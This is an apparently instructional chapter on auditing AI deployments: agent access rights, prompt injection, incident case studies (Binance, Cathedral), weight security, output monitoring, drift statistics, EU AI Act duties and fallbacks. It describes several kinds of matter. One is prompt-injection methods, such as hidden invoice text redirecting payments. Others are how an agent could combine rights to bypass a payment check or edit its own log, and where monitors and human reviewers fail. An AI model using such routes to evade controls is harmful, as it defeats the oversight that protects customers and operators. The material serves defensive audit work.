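The auditor then samples grants and removals of access. For grants, the auditor selects from the rights that exist in the system, not from the approved requests, and looks for the approval behind each one. For removals, the auditor gets the list of leavers from payroll and compares each leaving date with the date and time the account closed. If only 14 people with access left, the auditor can check them all. Staff who change jobs within the company are easier to miss, since they stay on the payroll and often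 keep their old rights. Access keys may still work after an account closes, so the auditor also checks whether anyone used a leaver's key after the leaving date.

Separation of duties means that no single person can build, approve and deploy the same change. The auditor draws up a grid with a row for each person and a column for each of these rights. The rows have to list people rather than accounts, because some engineers have two accounts. The deployment software also needs a row, because it can change the live system and anyone who can edit its scripts can use that right. To test the rule, the auditor tries to deploy an unapproved change to the system prompt in a test copy of the system.

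AI coding agents complicate two-person review. If an engineer's agent writes a change and a second agent started by the same engineer approves it, the log lists two names but only one person was involved. The criteria should state whether an agent's approval counts as the second review. It probably shouldn't count for changes to the instructions of a system that pays out money.

Small teams can't always separate duties, and someone may need to bypass this separation in an overnight emergency. In those cases, the auditor lists every use of the emergency account and checks whether an independent person reviewed it soon afterwards.

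Last, the auditor tests the log of privileged actions, such as adding users or changing settings. The auditor performs a harmless action, notes the time and checks that it appears in the log, then tries to delete the entry from the same administrator account. If the deletion works, the log is poor evidence of what administrators did. In a sound design, the system copies each entry within seconds to an uneditable store run by another team. The auditor can also switch off logging in a test copy of the system and see whether anyone gets an alert. AI agents need the same tests as administrators, because an agent that can run commands on the server holding its log can change that log.

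### What AI agents change

All these steps rely on the idea that an account does what its owner intends. With an AI agent, that is less certain.

An agent is easiest to set up if it logs in as the employee who uses it, but it can then do everything the employee can, and the log records both their actions under the employee's name. If the agent has its own identity, the software can allow only actions that both it and the employee are permitted to take. Suppose a handler at the invented insurer may open any customer's file and approve payments of up to €5,000, while the assistant may open only files with a current claim and approve up to €500. When the assistant works for that handler, the assistant's narrower rights should apply.

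Agents also tend to have broad tools, because a tool that runs any database query takes less work to build than a set of tools that each look up one kind of record. The auditor can compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used in the past 90 days. If it holds 31 permissions and has used 9, someone should justify the other 22, although a few may be for a yearly task.

An agent may take many actions that no person individually requested. For example, a handler who tells an agent to clear the backlog of water-damage claims may set off 3,000 lookups and 400 payments. The handler approved the goal but did not choose the payments, so the usual evidence of authorisation, a person's approval of each item, does not exist. The auditor has to check whether someone authorised the task within limits on its scope, cost and duration, and whether each action in the log includes a reference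 to that task.

The hardest problem is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads. For example, a customer could hide white text on an invoice's white background that tells the assistant to send the payment to a different bank account. The model receives the invoice and the insurer's instructions as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If it follows the hidden instructions, the payment system receives a valid request from an account authorized to make it, so an access review would find no exception.

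Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. Anyone who can send text to an AI agent can misuse its permissions in much the same way.

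Developers can train models to resist such instructions, but even a small failure rate is a problem when an attacker can keep trying. If the hypothetical assistant obeyed one in 200 hidden instructions, a fraud ring that filed 139 claims, each with a hidden instruction, would have about a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^139). The insurer therefore also needs limits that still apply when the model obeys a hidden instruction.

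### Controls on agents and their tests

| Control | How it works | Test | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identity | The agent has its own account, and a named employee is responsible for it | Pick actions from the log and see whether the entries identify the agent, the task and the person | Misuse of the agent's own rights |
| Short-lived credentials | The agent receives a key that expires within minutes | Copy a key in a test system, then try it after it expires and from another machine | An attacker who controls the agent's machine and requests new keys |
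| Allowlist | Software permits only named tools, data and destinations | Request something that is not on the list, then use a permitted tool in a forbidden way | Harmful use of permitted items |
| Approval above a limit | A person must approve large or irreversible actions | Submit cases just below and above the limit, and insert some that the approver should refuse | Many small actions, or careless approval |

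Software outside the model has to enforce these controls. A system prompt can forbid payments above €500, but hidden text in an invoice might override that instruction.

Allowlists are often too coarse. If the list lets the agent send email but does not restrict the recipients, an attacker can make the agent email customer records to any address. A stricter design uses two models. The first reads the customer's files but has no tools. It passes only a date, an amount and a category, in fixed formats, to the second model, which can act but never sees the files. To test this separation, the auditor hides instructions in an invoice and checks whether they reach the second model. A free-text field for "other remarks" would let them through. Fixed fields do not prevent a false invoice from passing a false amount to the second model.

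How well people check claims depends on how much time they have. Suppose the invented insurer has 20 handlers who each work 450 minutes a day. If 1,500 claims a day reach them, they can spend six minutes on each. If the insurer lowers the assistant's limit so that 6,000 claims reach them, they have 90 seconds for each. A lower limit looks safer but may lead to worse checks. To find out, the auditor can insert claims that a careful handler would refuse and count how many the handlers approve.

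### Testing the €500 limit

The payment system needs a daily cap as well as a limit on each payment. Without the cap, an attacker who took over the example assistant could make it pay €500 on all 10,000 claims, and the insurer would lose €5 million in a day. If the assistant normally pays an average of €130 on 6,000 claims a day, or €780,000, a cap of €1 million leaves some room for busy days and cuts the worst possible daily loss by 80%. Genuine claims may exceed the cap after a storm, so someone must be able to raise it, and the auditor has to test who can.

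The auditor runs the following tests in a copy of the payment system, using an account with exactly the assistant's rights.

| Request | What the payment system should do |
|---|---|
| Pay €500.00 on an open claim | Pay |
| Pay €500.01 | Refuse and send the claim to a handler |
| Pay €400 three times on one claim | Pay once and refuse the rest, because the total would exceed €500 |
| Send one €400 request twice, as software may do after a network fault | Pay once |
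| Pay €400 to an account that is not on the customer's record | Refuse |
| Pay €400 with no open claim | Refuse |
| Raise the limit, or approve a refused payment | Refuse, because the assistant lacks that right |

The assistant could get around the check on the bank account if it could also edit customer records. It could change the account number on the record and then pay €400 to the new account. Its access rights would allow both actions. The auditor therefore has to look at combinations of rights, as with people who can both build and approve a change. The insurer could remove the assistant's right to edit bank details, or block payments for a few days after any change to those details.

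These tests cover only the current settings, so the auditor also reads the limit's change history for the whole period. An engineer might have raised the limit to €50,000 for one evening, and a test the next morning would not reveal it.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. They went partly through an AI tool that Binance had built for its staff. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

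Binance published its account on 3 November. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that the attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and colleagues did. In September, they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and set an assignment that contained malware. On 20 October, they used the second engineer's computer and the AI tool to take over the computers of the first engineer and a third. On the first engineer's computer, they found a token (a digital key) for deploying containers, which are software packages that run on a company's servers. Nine days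 later, they logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the first engineer's stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script in it.

The script targeted the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. The attackers apparently did not need the wallets' private keys, and Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence that the keys had leaked. Like Hardy's compiler, the signing service had the necessary access rights, so the attackers only had to get requests to it.

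The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) cites a person familiar with the theft as saying that only a limited number of engineers had direct access to wallets. An auditor who reviewed only direct rights might have seen a short, sensible list. It would have been more useful to trace indirect access, which the auditor could have done by logging in as an engineer outside the wallet team and trying to use the AI tool to run a harmless command on a wallet engineer's computer. If that had worked, the list of people with wallet access should have included everyone who could use the tool.

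As a second test, an auditor could have copied a deployment token to another machine and reported a weakness if it still worked, as the stolen credentials did from a colleague's computer. Short expiry times might have helped less, because the attackers controlled the first engineer's computer and could perhaps have waited for a new token.

A rule that two people must approve each deployment might also have failed, because the attackers controlled the computers of two wallet engineers and might have been able to supply both approvals. The rule would have been stronger if the second approver worked in another team and had to press a button on a physical security key.

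Experts differ on how much the AI tool mattered. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considers the tool the only new element and thinks the other steps needed no AI. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, speaking to Muncaster, emphasised older controls, chiefly limits on what employees can download and run on a work laptop. These views are compatible, since better laptop controls might have stopped the malware and tighter rights for the AI tool might have confined the malware to one computer.

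Binance has not explained what the AI tool was for, which account it acted under, or how the attackers used it to reach the other two machines. They may have tricked the model with hidden instructions, or used permissions that the second engineer already had. It is also unclear whether Binance required a second approval for the deployment. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. In November, it hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security procedures (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*). Nearly everything known about how the theft unfolded comes from Binance, because outside reviewers have not yet published anything.

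### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Days before the Binance theft, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into business systems at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The agents took less than 12 hours and got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached salary records and internal messages. The systems handled sales, human resources and IT, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

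Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, telling Abdullahi that the agents had reached some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Both companies have an interest in how serious the break-in looks, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic sells a product that customers must trust with their data.

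An access review that covered only Anthropic's own accounts and servers could easily have missed this route. A fuller review would list every outside application that holds company data or can log in to the company's other systems. The auditor can compare that list with payments to suppliers and the applications connected to the company's sign-in service. For each application, the auditor then checks what someone without an account can open, what the account with the fewest permissions can open, and which other systems the application holds keys for.

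Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, writes that the agents exploited vulnerabilities in the software. If these were previously unknown flaws in a supplier's code, comparing access rights with roles would not have revealed them. Least privilege could still have reduced the damage by limiting the data each application could reach. A company can also hire a team to attack its systems with AI agents, under rules agreed in advance, to find out what the agents reach in 12 hours.

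It is unclear from press accounts how the flaws arose, how much data the agents could have taken with more time, and how much Cathedral's staff guided them. The amount of guidance matters to other companies because many more attackers could do the same if the agents worked mostly alone.

### Security levels for model weights

Companies that develop their own models also have to protect the weights. Someone who steals them can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw access.

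*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research institute RAND, proposed five security levels. Each is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | One professional hacker | Several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
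| SL4 | A leading state agency in a routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency in a priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND researchers advised developers to gather all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. They expected that protection against the most capable states would need much more investment over several years. Their estimates of attackers' budgets date from 2024, when AI agents could do far less of an attacker's work. The same money probably buys a stronger attack today, so a developer that met SL2 then may not meet it now.

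Companies have since described their own security in similar terms. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND security levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls included requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights and limiting outgoing network traffic. These documents set out the companies' own aims and measures, and neither is an independent auditor's opinion that the controls worked over a period.

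The traffic limit works because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte per second, which gives security staff time to notice. An auditor can test the limit by sending out a dummy file of the same size and recording when the system blocks it or someone raises an alarm. The auditor should also try several routes at once, since ten connections that each stay under the limit would cut the time to little more than a day.

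Auditors can test individual measures like this one, but a security level is a prediction about which attackers a developer could stop. To test SL3, a developer could hire ten experts to spend several months trying to steal a dummy set of weights. Their failure would be fair evidence that the developer could stop attackers of similar skill, although the hired team would probably not bribe or threaten employees as a criminal group might. Nobody can stage a realistic billion-dollar operation to test SL5, so a claim to have reached it would have to rest on the design of the controls and on what intelligence agencies know about real attackers.

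## Output monitoring

Access limits cap the damage that the invented claims assistant can do, but it can still make wrong decisions within those limits. For example, its permissions allow it to pay €300 for flood damage even when the policy excludes floods. To notice such errors, the insurer has to monitor the outputs. It records each one, checks it automatically, passes some to people for review and sends an alert when something looks wrong. The auditor tests each of these steps, because even a perfect log is of little use if nobody reads the alerts.

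### From log entry to action

For each output, the log should contain enough information to reconstruct the decision: the exact model version, the version of the standing instructions, the input, the passages retrieved from the policy library, every tool call and its result, the output and the time. The exact version matters because some suppliers offer a general model name that always points to the newest release. If the log records only that name, nobody can tell whether a run of bad decisions began with an update. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell auditors to look for logs tagged with the deployed version and for tracking of each call to a language model.

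*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, careless delegation and weak oversight, none of which appear in a log of inputs and outputs. At the hypothetical insurer, the entry "handler approved" is little evidence of a review. An auditor would learn more from a record of which documents the handler opened, how long the decision took and whether the handler changed anything.

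| Link | What should happen | What the auditor tests | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The system writes one complete entry per claim | Pick paid claims and try to reconstruct each decision from its entry | Entries lack the retrieved passages or the model version |
| Automatic checks | Software applies fixed rules, and a second model looks for errors | Submit outputs with known faults, and read the change history of the alarm thresholds | Someone raised a threshold during a busy week and left it there |
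| Human review | Handlers receive flagged claims and a random sample of the rest | Mix planted claims into the queue | Handlers clear the queue in bulk |
| Alert | A named duty manager gets a message and has one hour to respond | Trigger an alert at night or on a public holiday | The message goes to someone who has left |
| Action | The manager corrects the claim, looks for similar ones and can stop the assistant | Trace closed alerts to the correction | Staff fix one claim but not the cause |

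Companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It says they should instead document the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers a review, the escalation route and what happened when the system went wrong. For audit findings, the Cloud Security Alliance expects a plan with timestamps, an owner, a status and evidence of completion. The same format would suit alerts.

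### Following a planted error

Old alerts reveal only the errors that someone caught. To see how the whole chain handles an error, the auditor can plant one and follow it:

1. The auditor writes a false decision to pay €480 for flood damage under a policy that excludes floods. The payments team blocks that claim number in advance so that no money can leave.
2. An engineer inserts the decision into the live system, after the model and before the checks. The handlers and the duty manager do not know about the test.
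3. The auditor finds the log entry and notes the time.
4. The auditor checks whether the software flagged the claim, and when a handler opened it.
5. The auditor notes who received an alert, what that person did, and whether anyone searched for other flood claims.
6. The insurer marks the claim as a test, to keep it out of its statistics.

Where the claim gets stuck shows which part of the process is failing. If the software flagged it at 10:03 but no handler had opened it by the next evening, detection is working and the problem is staffing.

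Planting one error tests the route but gives little evidence of the detection rate. If the checks catch all of 29 planted errors, the sampling formula for exceptions gives 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of errors of that kind. Other kinds need their own tests. Some errors are plain from the text, while a reviewer can find others only by comparing the text with another document. The experiment in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used five errors of the first kind and three of the second. An auditor should also plant omissions, such as a missing paragraph on how to complain in a refusal letter.

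Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a detection rate based on them is more likely to be too high than too low. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into research papers, and human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not follow smoothly from the neighbouring sentences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that monitoring results are also harder to interpret when models recognise tests, since they may behave differently in use.

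### Measuring drift

Some faults don't show in any single output. Ben Burkett, a partner at the audit firm Linford & Co, gives the example of an invoice-approval model that suddenly starts rejecting many legitimate invoices because the data format has changed. The number of rejections would look wrong even if each one looked plausible by itself.

Banks commonly watch for such changes with the population stability index (PSI). Software sorts items into categories and compares each category's current share, *p*, with its share in a reference period, *q*:

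PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose the invented assistant approved 50% of broken-window claims in the reference month and approves 70% now. The index is

(0.7 − 0.5) ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

No term can be negative, so a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. If nothing has changed, the index is zero.

By custom, a population stability index below 0.10 needs no action, one from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for an investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. The window claims would call for an investigation. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to Lewis, who named the index in 1994 and gave the numbers in an example, without a statistical test to support them. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people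 use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes. The upper threshold also varies, and Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistics software, puts severe drift at 0.2.

Fixed thresholds are not adjusted for sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several settings. With ten equal categories and only 50 items, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of datasets even though nothing had changed. With 500 items and a real shift whose true index was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 0.03% of datasets. The second result is partly expected, because the index calculated from a large sample will be roughly its true value of 0.1. Whether a shift of that size matters depends on the business, which a fixed threshold does not reflect.

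With *B* categories and *n* items, chance alone produces an average index of about (*B* − 1)/*n*. For ten categories and 50 items, that is 0.18, which is in the range that calls for an investigation. If the hypothetical insurer gets 1,000 window claims a day, chance adds only about 0.001, and the customary thresholds become too lax. The approval rate could rise from 50% to 65%, or 150 extra approvals a day, and the index would still be only 0.09.

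Changes in rare categories barely move the index. If approvals of jewellery claims without a receipt rose from 10 a day to 100, or from 0.1% to 1% of the assistant's decisions, a two-category index would be about 0.02. An auditor should look for separate counts of the rare events that would do the most harm.

Potgieter and colleagues propose that the organisation first decide how much change it can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any category, and then calculate the alarm threshold from the sample size and the number of categories. The insurer then has to justify the five points, and the auditor can test the alarm by shifting a copy of last month's data by six percentage points.

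Even a well-chosen threshold detects only a change in the mix. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a new lender that checks the credit of an entire population for marketing. Everyone then has one more credit enquiry on file and looks riskier to a scoring model, though nobody's risk has changed. It is worse when the index misses a real problem. If the assistant still approved half of the window claims but picked the wrong half, the index would be zero.

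### False alarms

To find individual bad outputs, the insurer needs a detector, which may be a set of rules or another model. Suppose the detector checks 100,000 outputs, of which 0.1% are harmful, and that it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
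| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 8.3% of the alerts flag harmful outputs, so a reviewer reads about 12 to find one. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1,089 alerts takes 91 hours. The invented insurer produces 100,000 outputs in ten days, so it needs about nine hours of review a day for this detector alone.

If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alerts would be real. But adjusting a detector to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more harmful outputs. An auditor therefore needs both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, measured at the setting in use. A supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" is weak evidence, since a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate in this example.

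Random sampling is unlikely to find the ten missed outputs, just as it is unlikely to find poisoned documents. A random sample of 300 unflagged outputs has a 97% chance of including none of the ten, so the auditor learns more about rare errors from planted cases.

### What automatic monitors catch

A 90% detection rate is a high estimate for subtle errors. Some of the clearest recent measurements come from AI systems that review research papers, because researchers can plant errors and count how many the system finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors.

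*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, graded from subtle to blatant. Three systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Two open-weight models tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers caught at most 2.8% of all errors in either field, and under 5% even of the blatant ones. An auditor can therefore infer almost nothing from the label "AI reviewer" about how many errors a monitor catches.

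Litvak's result supports using several monitors at once, but Litvak did not measure false positives, which accumulate across monitors. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs could produce up to 2,997 false alarms per 100,000 outputs, compared with 999 for one detector.

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting something from the paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in language models that check AI-written clinical notes. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including different prompts and several votes per note, but none made detection good enough to use on individual notes.

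Ordinary software can check for required content that is known in advance. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) compared fixed rules with a language model given a single general prompt. The model found only two of 14 planted faults in style and program code, and neither of two faults in the reference list. Many of these faults were outside the main text or broke conventions that a general reviewer would not think to enforce. The invented insurer could use a fixed rule to check that every refusal letter contains the complaints paragraph, but such a rule cannot detect whether the letter ignores an important fact from the customer's own account.

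### How well people review AI output

Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation (cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

People tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and a real product would probably be wrong less often. Still, the drop among very experienced radiologists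 suggests that a reviewer's seniority is not good evidence that the review works.

Reviewers may also be unaware of how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or quietly defective. Many missed the quiet defects but were highly confident, although they had run only general checks that could not have exposed them. A claims handler who reads the assistant's well-written reasons but never opens the policy is making much the same mistake. An auditor should therefore give little weight to handlers' own view of how carefully they check.

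*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. If the invented insurer's handlers recognised a third of the 90 harmful outputs that the detector flagged, the whole chain would stop 30 of the original 100. Handlers might do better than the doctors because flags alert them to possible problems. They might do worse because 11 of every 12 flags are false, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

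Expectations also affect how carefully reviewers check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the researcher told it that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When it knew the true rate, it always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. The study tested only one model as reviewer, so it can only suggest how people might behave. But an auditor could reasonably ask what the insurer tells its handlers about the assistant's error rate, and where that number comes from.

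Making reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations from the AI are a less dependable remedy, because they can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. The insurer could hide the assistant's suggestion until the handler has chosen to pay or refuse. The auditor could then compare how many planted errors handlers catch with and without the suggestion on screen.

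This test is worth running at each company, because published results may not apply there. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. The amount of review needed is also hard to guess from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 claims a day, the difference is 960 reviews a day.

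### The FDA's letter to Purolea

On 2 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had told inspectors in October 2025 that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how to make each product.

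The FDA objected that nobody had checked whether the AI-drafted documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules, and it treated the missing review as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), the regulation on quality control units. It did not object to the use of AI for drafting. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output or recommendation used for this work.

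Inspectors also found that the company had shipped drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. The company replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. A reviewer who only read the AI's documents for mistakes could have missed this omission too. An auditor in such a case should list what the regulations require and look for each item in the company's documents.

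The letter is weaker evidence that AI caused the company's problems. Inspectors also saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit had not reviewed batch records before release, which is a basic duty of drug manufacturers whether or not they use AI. The FDA does not identify a particular error in an AI-written document, so the case is mainly about a missing control.

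### Articles 12, 26 and 72 of the AI Act

The FDA could rely on long-standing rules about drug records. The EU's AI Act adds specific logging and monitoring duties for high-risk systems and divides them between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 12 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires automatic logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The article specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. Providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*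 suggests that a log of each model call can serve all three purposes, with drift detection as one form of monitoring after sale.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance can meet the monitoring duty by following those rules, and they keep the logs with the records those rules require.

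The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Their technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan.

The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postpones Articles 12 and 26, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the earliest. It does not postpone Article 72, but this makes little practical difference, because providers must monitor compliance with requirements that start no sooner.

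None of the three articles sets a detection rate, a limit on false alarms or a deadline for reading an alert. A deployer could keep every log for six months and still miss most harmful outputs. As with the Act's data rules, the auditor has to add measurable criteria, such as "a handler opens every flagged claim within four hours".

### The privacy objection to full logging

A complete log of the hypothetical claims assistant would contain photographs of people's homes, bank details, and sometimes medical facts or an account of a burglary. It would duplicate the claims archive and expose it to engineers and reviewers who had no reason to see the original. The completeness that makes the log useful to auditors would also make it valuable to thieves. EU data protection law allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and the AI Act leaves that law in force.

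Software can redact a log entry before saving it, replacing names, account numbers and addresses with labels. This protects customers if someone steals the log, but it can remove evidence. If the assistant paid the wrong account, an entry that reads "paid to [account]" will not show the error. Redaction can also remove part of a hidden instruction in an invoice, and it will miss some personal details in free text.

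With hashing, the log holds a hash of the customer's invoice instead of a readable copy. The invoice stays in the claims system under its usual access rules, and an auditor with permission can fetch it and check it against the hash. Hashing does not hide short entries well. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone with a computer can hash them all and look for a match. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret number held by another team, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Once the insurer deletes the invoice, nobody can use the hash to reconstruct the decision.

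Retention limits reduce the amount of data at risk at any one time, but they can also remove entries the auditor needs. If the insurer deletes entries after six months and the auditor arrives in January to examine the previous year, the entries from the first half are gone. The auditor can avoid this by drawing a sample every quarter. Alternatively, the insurer can keep full entries for longer when a check flagged the claim or the customer complained, along with a random 1% of the rest, or about 100 a day. Software has to select that 1% automatically, since staff could leave out embarrassing entries.

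These measures work better together. The insurer could give engineers a log with only versions, times, amounts and hashes, and keep the full text in a separate store for a shorter period. Opening a full entry would require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the system would record each access. The auditor can test this by trying to open a full entry without a reason, and by comparing the reasons staff gave during the year with the alerts they were working on.

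## Fallback procedures

Suppose an alert shows that the example claims assistant is paying for flood damage that the policy excludes. Someone has to decide who or what will handle the next claim, as they would if the model's supplier had an outage. Without a fallback procedure, a duty manager has to improvise, possibly outside working hours.

### Five kinds of fallback

The triggers and times below are examples for the invented insurer.

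| Fallback | Trigger | Who can start it | Time to take effect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or defer one output | A document is missing, or an automatic check fails | The software, or a handler | Seconds, then a wait in the handlers' queue | The model is confidently wrong and defers nothing, or it defers too much |
| Switch to fixed rules or another model | More than 5% of requests to the supplier fail for five minutes | The software, or the duty engineer | A few minutes | The other model reads the instructions differently, or has the same supplier |
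| Roll back | Errors rise after an update | The duty engineer, with a second person's approval | Ten minutes to several hours | The old version is no longer available, or does not work with newer data |
| Hand the work to people | No model has worked for half an hour, or staff no longer trust the outputs | The claims manager | An hour or more | There are too few handlers, or they are out of practice |
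| Shut down | Someone suspects an attack, or wrong payments continue | Anyone on duty | Under a minute | Payments already in the queue still go out |

The assistant defers claims to human handlers every day, and the number of handlers limits how many it can defer. The insurer's 20 handlers can process 1,500 claims a day at six minutes each, which is 15% of the assistant's 10,000 daily claims. If an update makes the model more cautious and it defers 20%, the backlog grows by 500 claims a day, even though each deferral looks sensible by itself.

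Fixed rules are cruder than a second model but depend on fewer outside services. During an outage, an insurer could use ordinary software to pay claims under €100 from customers with a valid policy and no other claim that year, and hold the rest. Some false claims would get through, and the insurer should decide beforehand how many it can accept, because a manager facing a growing queue may accept too many.

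Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model, dataset or configuration. Restoring the model alone may not help if staff changed the standing instructions and the policy library in the same week, so the insurer needs a record of which versions worked together. The insurer also can't restore a model that only the supplier held and has since retired, and a rollback doesn't recover money the assistant has already paid out. To test a rollback, the auditor can ask engineers to restore last month's combination in a test copy, run 200 saved claims through it and compare the decisions with the log. A few decisions will differ because a language model can give different answers to the same input, so the criteria should state how many differences are acceptable. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors who review changes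 to AI features ask for rollback plans or records of tests.

Stopping the model may leave its earlier requests running. The auditor can submit 50 claims in a test copy, press stop and count the payments that go out afterwards. If the assistant has told a customer that a claim is approved but has not yet paid it, a handler has to find that claim and finish it. The auditor should also ask night staff whether they would press stop, since people who expect blame for a false alarm tend to wait.

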